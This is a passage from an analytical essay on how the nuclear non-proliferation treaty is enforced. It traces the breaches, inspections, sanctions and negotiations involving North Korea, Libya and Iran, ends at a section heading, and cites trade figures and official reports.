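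This condition would not have stopped Iraq, which had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material and then broken the agreement. The condition mainly denied countries outside the NPT a commercial advantage over members. Another decision from the same meeting was more relevant to Iraq, which had run a large and very successful network to buy equipment for its enrichment plants. The suppliers agreed to control some 65 types of equipment and material with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Their *1992 Public statement Warsaw* described this as filling "a significant gap".

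### How much depended on Kuwait

Canada's governor told the Board in September 1991 that the Security Council had been able to agree essentially because Iraq was the aggressor in the Gulf War. Iraq's defeat had given the inspectors unusual authority, he said, which they might not have the next time a state broke its safeguards agreement. The text of the ceasefire resolution, *Resolution 687 (1991)*, supports him. In it, the Council expressed concern at reports that Iraq had sought weapons material contrary to the NPT, but it also wanted assurance of Iraq's peaceful intentions in light of its invasion of Kuwait. The timing also helped because, as Gordon points out, the permanent members were no longer blocking one another as the Soviet Union collapsed.

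Iraq's case is therefore weak evidence that NPT members will punish a state for breaking the treaty. No government had to decide whether a secret enrichment plant alone justified a war or a trade embargo, because both had begun before the plant was found. The case is better evidence of what inspectors can do with unlimited access and the Security Council's backing. The reforms that followed are also better evidence for the treaty than the punishment is, since the invasion of Kuwait did not oblige other states to accept wider inspections at home or give up export sales.

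Detection depended on the war even more than punishment did. Without the war, inspectors would probably have kept visiting the same quarter of Tuwaitha twice a year while Iraq completed an enrichment programme that it expected to produce large amounts of bomb material by the mid-1990s.

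## North Korea: breach, withdrawal and a bomb

Unlike in Iraq, inspectors in North Korea found signs of cheating without the help of a war, two months after they arrived. North Korea had joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty allows only eighteen months to negotiate a safeguards agreement, but North Korea's did not come into force until 10 April 1992. By then, the IAEA knew from Iraq how much a state could hide.

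### Plutonium that did not match

North Korea's nuclear centre at Yongbyon had a small reactor and a plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory, for extracting plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. North Korea told the agency that it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, and let inspectors sample the plutonium and the waste.

Inspectors could test this account because plutonium's mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and the waste from an extraction should match the plutonium that came out. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. North Korea had probably extracted more plutonium than it admitted. The agency could not tell whether the undeclared amount was "grams or kilograms", which could be the difference between a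 laboratory experiment and a bomb.

The IAEA noted in 1993 that mistakes in a first declaration are common and that a state and its inspectors usually clear them up. North Korea explained some minor discrepancies but not the major ones, so the agency asked to take samples at two places near the plant. It suspected that North Korea had stored nuclear waste there. IAEA officials had briefly visited one of the places in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. They later learned that it had another floor below ground.

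North Korea refused to let the inspectors return. It objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party, which the agency had learned to do in Iraq. On 9 February 1993, the Director General asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused that too, and on 12 March it announced it was leaving the NPT, citing American nuclear threats and the agency's bias.

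On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It also found, under Article 19 of North Korea's safeguards agreement, that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons. The Board referred both findings to the Security Council, which adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit the inspectors. At China's insistence, it did not mention sanctions.

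North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, the anti-nuclear organisation WISE International reported at the time.

### The Agreed Framework

North Korea now claimed to be partly inside the treaty. In a document circulated by the United Nations (1994), it argued that the United States had accepted its "current unique NPT status", under which it owed the inspectors only limited access. The IAEA replied that the safeguards agreement remained fully in force. In practice, North Korea let the inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals.

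In May 1994, North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor. It claimed that the fuel was the reactor's first load, and the inspectors had wanted to check this by examining the fuel as it came out. If the fuel was a replacement, North Korea could have extracted plutonium from an earlier load. North Korea removed the fuel in a way that made this impossible to check. In response, the Board suspended all technical assistance except for medicine, and North Korea resigned from the IAEA three days later.

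Former US President Jimmy Carter went to North Korea that June and eased the crisis. On 21 October, the United States and North Korea concluded the Agreed Framework. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (the DPRK is North Korea) sets out the terms. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its existing reactors and the plants that served them. In return, the United States would arrange for new power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. An international consortium, KEDO, would build them, and North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil in the meantime.

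The freeze covered the working reactor, the plutonium plant, the fuel factory and two unfinished reactors. The unfinished reactors mattered most because they would have had a combined electrical capacity of 250 megawatts, compared with 5 for the working one. Reactors of the same type make plutonium roughly in proportion to their power, so North Korea could eventually have produced about fifty times as much each year. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to verify the freeze.

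The agreement also rewarded a state that had defied inspectors with power stations that an honest member would have had to buy. The United States tried to limit this by requiring North Korea to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before KEDO delivered the key nuclear parts. But this allowed North Korea to postpone explaining the missing plutonium. The IAEA estimated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to verify the original declaration. By 2002, KEDO planned to deliver the first key parts in mid-2005, so the verification work had to start by mid-2002. North Korea refused to discuss a programme for this work, and seventeen rounds of technical talks made no progress on the main issues. KEDO was also late, pouring the concrete for the first reactor in August 2002, although the original aim was to finish it in 2003.

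The Agreed Framework collapsed a few months later over uranium. In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The freeze covered no enrichment plants, but the safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material, so a secret programme would have violated it. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in December. North Korea responded by ending the freeze. It began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December.

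The freeze delayed North Korea's plutonium production by eight years, and one of the two larger reactors was still under construction in 2007. The Agreed Framework did not settle what North Korea had done before 1994 or stop the country from seeking another route to a bomb.

### One day's notice

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. Article X requires three months' notice, but North Korea counted the notice from 1993, which it had suspended with one day left.

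This is a weak argument. The article does not provide for suspending a notice, and the notice period gives the other parties and the Security Council time to respond. If a state could suspend its notice with a day to go and revive it ten years later, any member could give notice once and then keep the right to leave overnight. Even if North Korea had to begin a new three-month period, that period would have ended in April 2003. To show that North Korea is still a party today, a government would have to argue that the notice itself was defective, for example because North Korea did not properly notify every party or describe the extraordinary events that the article requires.

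Nobody has ruled on whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT. The IAEA is not a party itself and says it cannot determine who belongs to the treaty. According to its fact sheet, neither the treaty's parties, nor its three depositary governments (the United States, Britain and Russia), nor the Security Council had issued an agreed statement. In 2006, the Council demanded that North Korea "return" to the treaty, which suggests that it had left, yet the UN still counts it as a party. Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so a single objection can keep out any ruling. In 2026, negotiators dropped even a paragraph mentioning North Korea's weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

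Leaving open whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid has some advantages for the other parties. If they accepted the withdrawal, they would confirm that a state can build up its nuclear industry as a member, break the rules and then leave legally. If they rejected it, they would have to describe a state with dozens of nuclear weapons as a non-nuclear-weapon member. The ambiguity has not spared North Korea any penalties, because the Security Council's sanctions bind it whether or not it belongs to the NPT. Leaving would also not excuse its earlier breaches.

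The Security Council did not use the time that a proper three-month notice period would have given it. The Board referred North Korea to the Council again on 12 February 2003. The Council discussed the case on 9 April, one day before that period would have ended, and expressed "concern".

### The tests and the sanctions

North Korea then negotiated with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea in the six-party talks. In September 2005, it promised to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees. On 9 October 2006, it tested a nuclear device.

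The Security Council imposed its first sanctions five days later, thirteen and a half years after the IAEA Board first reported the breach. Until then, the Council had made requests and expressed concern. In the deterrence formula given earlier, the chance of detection was high, but the penalty was close to zero during the years when it might have changed North Korea's mind.

The talks led to another freeze. Inspectors returned in July 2007 and confirmed that North Korea had shut down five plants. In September 2008 they removed their seals from the plutonium plant at North Korea's request. They left the country in April 2009, after North Korea ended all cooperation, and have not returned.

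North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 and launched more than 120 ballistic missiles. The Security Council responded with ten sanctions resolutions. The first, Resolution 1718, imposed an arms embargo and demanded that North Korea abandon its weapons. After the second test, in 2009, the Council set up a panel of experts to investigate violations. The resolutions of 2016 and 2017 targeted the whole economy, banning exports such as coal and limiting yearly imports of refined oil. Russia and China could have vetoed any of the ten resolutions but let them all pass.

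The sanctions had a large effect on recorded trade. The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026) and The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Exports Hit Five-Year High Last Year at $360 Million* (2025) give export figures from KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency. *북중 교역 9년 만에 최대…1~10월 25억 달러 돌파* (함, 2026), a Korean-language Voice of America report, gives Chinese customs figures for the first ten months of each year.

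| Year | North Korea's exports to all countries, full year | Its trade with China, January to October |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,770 million | $4,361 million |
| 2018 | – | $1,954 million |
| 2019 | $278 million | $2,244 million |
| 2020 | $89 million | – |
| 2021 | $82 million | $227 million |
| 2024 | $360 million | – |
| 2025 | $469 million | $2,145 million |
| 2026 | – | $2,527 million |

North Korea's exports fell by 84 per cent between 2017 and 2019, the fairest period for judging the effect of sanctions. The collapse in 2020 and 2021 is weak evidence of that effect, because North Korea closed its borders to keep out Covid-19. Measuring from 2017 may understate the full effect, since earlier sanctions were already in force that year. *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea's Economic Recovery* (Jones, 2026) puts trade with China at only about half its 2014 peak.

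China accounted for 98 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade in 2025, so the economic sanctions have depended heavily on one government. Oh Gyeong-seob, an analyst quoted in the Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea-China trade reaches post-Covid high as new border bridge opens*, thinks China used to limit this trade because it wanted to look like a responsible major power. He believes it has become less cautious as its rivalry with the United States has grown.

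### Russia ends the monitoring

Russia went further than China by buying North Korean ammunition for the war in Ukraine, in violation of the arms embargo. Shipments began in September 2023. The UN panel of experts began to investigate, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the resolution that would have renewed the panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April.

The veto ended the monitoring but not the sanctions, which stay in force until the Council votes to change them. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China can each veto any attempt to lift the sanctions or add new ones. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, says in its *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) that Russia and China argue the sanctions harm ordinary North Koreans and the United States has offered too little to bring the country back to talks. By then, the Council's members had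 not agreed on that year's chair of the committee that oversees the sanctions.

In October 2024, eleven countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the panel's work. The members include the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. North Korea calls the team illegal, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. Some members of the Security Council doubt that the team has the authority of a UN body. It had published two reports by August 2026, while the panel had published two a year.

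The first of them, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), relies heavily on information from member governments that it does not name. One of these governments estimated that Russian ships carried up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that uses public information, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million for the longer period from August 2023 to March 2025, though it counted fewer types of ammunition. The exact number is uncertain, but the trade is not in serious doubt. Independent investigators examined missile wreckage in Ukraine and identified it as North Korean. One missile had apparently been made in 2024, the year Russia fired it.

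North Korea also sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, according to a member government, and more than 11,000 soldiers, whose deployment both countries acknowledged in April 2025. The monitoring team believes that what Russia has given in return has included air defence equipment, refined oil above the UN limit, and battlefield data that helped North Korea to improve its missiles. Russia was helping a weapons programme that, as a permanent member of the Security Council, it was supposed to help punish.

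Official trade figures leave out much of North Korea's income. South Korea's intelligence service believes that North Korea exported 1.5 million tons of banned coal in 2025 and imported more than seven times the permitted amount of refined oil, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). The US government accuses North Korea of stealing over $2 billion in cryptocurrency that year, as reported in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That sum is more than four times the value of its recorded exports and would almost cover its trade deficit of $2.19 billion, although thieves can rarely spend the full value of what they steal. Both governments are hostile to North Korea, and their estimates are hard to check now that no UN panel exists.

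### The arsenal in 2026

According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. In April, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, put the arsenal at "a few dozen". *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a think tank's estimate that is more than double the usual figures. Estimates vary widely partly because outsiders have to use what they can see of North Korea's plants to infer how much material it makes.

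The arsenal is likely to keep growing. Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that North Korea had finished the outside of another extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, after starting work in mid-September. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) adds that North Korea is thought to enrich uranium at two other sites. The agency monitors this activity through satellite images and public sources. In September, its members passed a resolution expressing "growing concern", and the North Korean leader's sister, Kim Yo-jong, called her country's nuclear status "absolute".

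### Did the punishment work?

On one reading of this history, the sanctions isolated the cheater. They cut off most of North Korea's legal exports but left every other member bound by its promises. Even after several years of recovery, North Korea's exports in 2025 were about a quarter of their 2017 level. Income per person is 28 times as high in South Korea as in the North. Jones reports that the North Korean currency lost about three-quarters of its value against the dollar in the two years from May 2024, while the price of rice rose more than fivefold. Sanctions still keep out foreign investment, and The Straits Times' *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026) cites a researcher who thinks large joint projects with China will remain difficult until the Council lifts the sanctions.

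On the other reading, North Korea got what it wanted and outlasted the punishment. It had tested one device when the sanctions began, and it now has dozens of warheads. South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korea's economy grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025 and has overtaken its 2017 level, though Jones warns that these estimates are uncertain. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, has hosted China's president and made a state visit to Beijing. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) describes the US president as eager to meet him. Kim has said that he could return to talks if the United States respects North Korea's status as a nuclear state.

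The second reading fits North Korea better. The sanctions made it poorer but did not stop it from building weapons, and the strictest came after it already had the weapons. Russia later stopped enforcing the sanctions because it needed shells, and China relaxed its enforcement because it wanted an ally against the United States. These motives explain North Korea's recent recovery better than fear of its bomb, which the section on theory suggested might keep other states from punishing a cheater. Sanctions with no end date still depend on the enforcers' other interests, which changed about six years after the strictest measures. By the earlier formula, a penalty lasting six years deters less than half as much as a permanent one.

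The first reading is stronger when applied to the other members. North Korea was already poor and cut off, and its leaders could let the population bear most of the losses. A country that depends on trade would lose far more from the same sanctions, so they could deter it even though they did not deter North Korea. To withstand them, it would also need a protector as useful as China and, later, a customer as desperate as Russia. South Korea and Japan, the neighbours with most to fear, have not built nuclear weapons.

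These governments may have had other reasons for their restraint, so it does not prove that the sanctions deterred them. But if they stayed non-nuclear partly because North Korea looked so miserable, its recovery since 2023 could harm the treaty more than its first test did. It is too early to tell, because any government that changed its mind as a result would have had only about three years to act and would probably do so in secret.

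## Libya: a programme given up by negotiation

Two months after North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, Libya sent Britain a secret message offering to discuss its hidden weapons programmes. Libya gave them up that December, although the IAEA had not found its nuclear programme and nobody had invaded.

Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 because the Soviet Union made this a condition of selling it a research reactor, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the foreign pressure on Libya. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had already tried to buy a finished bomb from China, and he later tried Pakistan and India, but all three refused.

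### What Libya bought

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme, ran a network of middlemen and workshops that sold equipment for enriching uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) dates his first meeting with a Libyan official to January 1984. Khan offered centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the uranium-235. Libya says its official thought the technology too demanding. Libya agreed to buy some centrifuges in 1991, but a UN embargo over terrorism disrupted the deal the next year. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, and some of it went to Iran.

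Libya went back to the network in 1995 and bought much more.

| What Libya received | When | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 assembled centrifuges of an early type (L-1) and parts for 200 more | 1997 | One ran successfully by October 2000; Libya began linking others together but finished no set |
| About 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process | 2000–01 | Libya stored it |
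| Two centrifuges of a later type (L-2), then parts towards an order of 10,000 | 2000; parts mainly from December 2002 | No rotating parts arrived for the large order |
| Documents on designing and making a bomb | Late 2001 or early 2002 | The IAEA found no sign that anyone had worked from them |

Libya was still far from a bomb. Unless a supplier had already enriched the gas, 2 tonnes of it contained less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, below the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Libya had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger but had no plant to turn it into more gas.

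The political scientist Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in *They Will Laugh at Us*, therefore calls the project a plan rather than a programme. The chapter disagrees, arguing that Gaddafi believed in the project, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and thought in 2003 that he was a few years from success. Both views could be right, since Braut-Hegghammer's concerns Libya's abilities and the chapter's concerns its intentions. If the chapter is right about Gaddafi's beliefs, he gave up something he valued.

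### Why inspectors missed it

When safeguards began in 1980, Libya declared a research reactor and a small test assembly, both at Tajura. Between 1984 and 1990 it secretly irradiated uranium in that reactor and extracted a little plutonium, much as Iraq did. Libya kept its centrifuges elsewhere. If, as it says, it tested them without nuclear material, the tests would not have caused a discrepancy in its nuclear material accounts. Inspectors later found particles of enriched uranium on some of the equipment, apparently already there when it arrived from abroad, but they could take samples only once they knew about the equipment. Libya accepted the Additional Protocol only after it had confessed.

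Suppliers in other countries had little reason to notice either. The IAEA lists thirteen countries where firms or workshops contributed to the centrifuge order. Engineers who designed a plutonium plant for a different middleman in 1986 knew the work was secret and the plant had to suit a hot, dry climate, but they did not know who the customer was.

*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) describes how the CIA watched Khan's network for years, because acting on the first evidence might have left most of it intact. George Tenet, the agency's director, often briefed only the president on it. With so few people informed in Washington, the IAEA's inspectors probably knew very little.

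### From Lockerbie to the announcement

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States charged two Libyan agents in 1991. Libya did not hand them over, and in 1992 the Security Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country. The next year the Council froze Libyan funds abroad and restricted sales of oil equipment. These sanctions were unrelated to the NPT. The United States had its own, broader sanctions.

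By the late 1990s, African and Arab governments were pressing the Council to lift its sanctions. Britain and the United States proposed a compromise in which the Lockerbie suspects would be tried under Scottish law in the Netherlands, and the Council suspended the sanctions when the suspects arrived there in April 1999. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, cite an American negotiator's account that Libya offered to end its weapons programmes in secret talks the following month. The Americans wanted to settle Lockerbie first because the victims' families were insisting on it and intelligence reports showed no urgent threat from Libya's weapons.

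Libya agreed in August 2003 to pay the families $2.7 billion, and the Council formally lifted its sanctions in September. The United States abstained and kept its own sanctions, partly citing Libya's weapons programmes, as the Arms Control Association reported. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that separating the two sets of sanctions helped because Libya could settle one dispute at a time.

The secret message about weapons came from Gaddafi's son Saif and the Libyan intelligence chief, Musa Kusa. A British official delivered it to Tenet on 21 March 2003, the day after the invasion of Iraq began. Meetings in April, May and August made little progress, because the Americans refused to offer anything until they could verify that Libya had disarmed. In September, Gaddafi told the CIA's negotiator, Stephen Kappes, that he might accept "visits" by experts but objected to inspections.

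That autumn, the CIA learned that Khan's network was sending centrifuge parts to Libya on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. With the consent of Germany and Italy, the ship went to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers holding thousands of parts. The manifest listed the contents as used machine parts. On 7 October a British officer confronted the Libyans, who replied that people unaware of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. Twelve days later, the first American and British experts started work in Libya.

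The Libyans still disclosed as little as they could. They admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and handed over the bomb documents only in December, after Kappes and his British counterpart had shown them more evidence. Negotiators in London on 16 December took six hours to agree on what Libya would say in public. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, then telephoned Gaddafi and promised to respond positively if Libya made a clear statement. Libya made the announcement on 19 December.

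### Why Gaddafi agreed

President George W. Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq. Libya's message arrived as the war started, and its announcement came six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Robert Joseph, who negotiated for the United States in London, sensed that the capture weighed heavily on the Libyans, according to Tobey. (Both men worked for Bush and had some reason to think well of his policy.)

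Saddam Hussein's capture is the weakest part of this explanation. Libya had already admitted to the programme by then, and *They Will Laugh at Us* reports that seeing him on television made Gaddafi hesitate. Fear of invasion may well have prompted the approach in March. But Libya had made a similar offer in 1999, and Gaddafi had carried on with the programme after American aircraft bombed one of his homes in 1986.

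Economic need explains the earlier offer better. Libya's output fell by 30 per cent in 1993 and grew by less than 1 per cent a year on average from 1992 to 1998. Its oil industry depended on American equipment, and the head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for parts. Sanctions caused only some of this, since oil prices were low and Gaddafi managed the economy badly.

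This explanation does not easily account for Libya ordering most of its centrifuges after the UN suspended its sanctions. Libya's annual oil revenue rose from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion in 2000–03. According to American intelligence reports, the suspension also made it easier for Libya to buy weapons technology. Jentleson and Whytock answer that American sanctions still kept out the equipment and investment that the oilfields needed. Libya therefore still had a reason to want a deal, but it evidently hoped to get one without giving up the centrifuges, or wanted to keep both options open.

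The seizure of the *BBC China* made that harder. It explains why Libya let the experts in so soon afterwards, but not why Libya had begun talking more than six months earlier. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, Libya consistently admitted only what the other side already knew.

Gaddafi also needed to believe that confessing would end the pressure. Jentleson and Whytock consider force a real factor but probably not the most important one. They find that the Libyans repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States wanted a change of policy, not of government. *They Will Laugh at Us* goes further and argues that from 1998 Libya held out because it doubted these assurances, not because the threats were too weak. Iraq's leaders had faced the same problem in the 1990s.

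The most plausible account is that Libya wanted American sanctions lifted, the war made a deal more urgent, and the seizure ended Libya's attempt to bargain while hiding its main purchase. Nobody can measure how much each mattered, because Libya's records of the decision may not have survived the 2011 civil war.

### A finding without a penalty

On 10 March 2004, the IAEA Board found that Libya's past failures to report material and activities constituted non-compliance. In its resolution, the Board commended Libya for correcting the breach and asked for the required referral to the Security Council to be made "for information purposes only". This allowed the Board to record the violation without asking anyone to punish it. Annan (2004) forwarded the resolution to the Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*. In April, the UN Security Council (2004) took note of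 the resolution in *Statement by the President of the Security Council*, and it imposed no penalty.

The United States let its citizens travel to Libya again in February 2004, began easing its economic sanctions in April and had lifted most of them by September. Among the states that broke their NPT obligations, Libya is the clearest case of a penalty ending when the state returned to compliance. The American sanctions also concerned terrorism, though, so the penalty was not purely a nuclear one.

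Leniency of this kind weakens deterrence. If a cheater expects to end a penalty by confessing after one year, the earlier formula, with δ at 0.9, gives it only a tenth of the loss from a permanent penalty. But a state that expects no relief has no reason to confess. Libya was probably not treated generously enough to encourage imitators, because by 2003 it had been under American sanctions for about two decades and its spending had not produced a bomb.

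Libya also had to let the inspectors check its account, and it gave them more access than the Additional Protocol required. In 2008 the agency reported that the issues it had raised were "no longer outstanding". It described many of Libya's statements as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a claim but no credible evidence against it. The agency still did not know where the uranium gas had come from.

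### Closing the supply routes

Khan's customers could break the NPT with help from people the treaty did not bind. Pakistan was outside the treaty, and a private middleman could divide an order among workshops that each made harmless-looking parts. In September 2003, Tenet showed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, stolen copies of Khan's designs. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for several years.

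The United States had meanwhile started the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members agree to use their existing legal powers to stop suspicious cargoes. CSIS's *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative* reports that it grew from eleven countries in 2003 to more than a hundred. American officials presented the *BBC China* operation as the initiative's first great success. But John Wolf, a former senior official responsible for non-proliferation, called the operation "separate" from the initiative, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*. Kappes told Tobey that it was part of the initiative.

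The Arms Control Association traces the disagreement partly to the initiative's ambiguity. The initiative has no headquarters or staff of its own, so it is hard to say which operations belong to it. Germany and Italy could have consented to the search without it, so the seizure is better evidence that sharing intelligence works than that the initiative does. Joseph later credited the initiative with helping to stop more than thirty shipments, but governments keep most of the details secret.

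On 28 April 2004, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups and individuals, and to control its exports of related materials. The resolution also binds states outside the NPT, including Pakistan, which voted for it as a Council member. A committee reviews what governments have done, but the resolution sets no penalty for those that do little. It would have given prosecutors in more countries a law to use against Khan's suppliers, though they would still have needed information about what the parts were for.

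### Did disarming leave Gaddafi exposed?

In March 2011, the United States, Britain, France and other countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, after the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry claimed that the West had used promises of security to disarm Libya and then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi the same week for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. North Korean officials raised Libya's case again in 2018, when John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, proposed it as a model for North Korea's disarmament.

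These statements are poor evidence of why either country acted as it did. North Korea had tested two bombs before 2011, and both governments wanted to justify programmes they already had. Both also bargained over their programmes later. In February 2012, North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear tests and enrichment at Yongbyon in return for food aid, though the deal collapsed within weeks. Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015. But neither deal required the state to give up its whole programme, as Libya had, so Gaddafi's example may still have made both governments less willing to go that far.

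It is also uncertain whether keeping the programme would have saved Gaddafi. Libya had no working enrichment plant in 2003, and Britain and the United States knew what it was buying. If he had refused to disarm, he might have faced an attack years earlier. A finished bomb could have deterred foreign air strikes in 2011, but it would have been little use against rebels in his own cities.

The argument has force even if the people making it are insincere. Gaddafi had asked repeatedly for assurances about his government's survival, and eight years later the countries that gave them helped to overthrow it. They acted because of the uprising, not his old weapons programme, but a ruler deciding whether to disarm will care more about the outcome than the reason. The next government to receive such assurances has reason to doubt them, so a negotiated end like Libya's is harder to repeat. Most NPT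 members have no secret programme to trade away, so Gaddafi's fate gives them much less reason to reconsider their position.

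## Iran: two decades of findings, sanctions and war

Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts from the network that supplied Libya, but its engineers got the machines to work. Since 2002, other governments have responded with inspections, two non-compliance findings, UN sanctions, an oil embargo, a negotiated deal and two bombing campaigns. Iran was still a party to the NPT in late November 2026, but the IAEA could not say where the country's most highly enriched uranium was.

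### From Natanz to the Security Council

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which lets a reactor produce plutonium from natural uranium. Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach, because Iran's arrangements with the IAEA at the time required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

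The breaches involved Iran's past work with uranium. It had imported almost two tonnes from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had used some of it to test centrifuges in a Tehran workshop. It had also tried to enrich uranium with lasers and had separated a little plutonium. Iran at first claimed it had developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium. It dropped this claim after inspectors took surface samples at the workshop, a technique the agency had used in Iraq.

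The Board could have found Iran in non-compliance in November 2003, when it had most of this evidence. It deplored the breaches instead, because Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. That arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant at Isfahan that makes the gas for centrifuges.

On 24 September 2005, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China abstained. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, promising to decide on the report's "timing and content" later. In January 2006, Iran broke the agency's seals at Natanz to resume enrichment work. On 4 February, the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, and this time Russia and China voted in favour.

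Iran responded by ceasing to apply the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified, and it responded to later criticism in similar ways. Its safeguards agreement obliges it to accept ordinary inspections, but it can withdraw any access it has granted beyond that.

### Sanctions and the 2015 deal

In July 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and the Council passed four sanctions resolutions between December 2006 and June 2010. They banned sales of nuclear and missile technology, froze the assets of people and firms involved in the programme, and eventually barred sales of tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Russia and China voted for all four. The United States and the European Union then added much tougher sanctions of their own. In 2012, the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that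 handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half in about two years.

Iran had one set of 164 centrifuges installed in early 2006 and about 19,000 centrifuges in 2013. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders revealed that it had also been building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, probably because it realised that the three governments knew.

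The sanctions brought Iran to negotiate. On 14 July 2015, it concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the EU. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than about 203 kilograms of enriched uranium, and not enrich at Fordow. For ten years, it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. It also agreed to remove the core of the Arak reactor. American officials estimated that Iran had been two or three months away from producing enough material for one bomb, and that these limits would extend the time to at least a year.

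Under the deal, Iran began applying the Additional Protocol again. It also agreed to let the agency monitor its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25, so that it would have to hide a whole supply chain to equip a secret plant. If inspectors and Iran disagreed about access to a suspicious site, they and the other parties had 24 days to settle the matter. In return, the UN, the EU and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after the agency confirmed that Iran had carried out the first steps.

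The deal did not require Iran to make the kind of confession Libya had made. In December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on work relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that some of this work had continued until 2009. Iran denied this, but the Board still closed the inquiry.

The negotiators also had to decide how to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, since Russia or China could normally veto them. Under their solution, known as snapback, any party to the deal could complain to the Security Council of serious non-performance. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote. The snapback clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

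### The American exit

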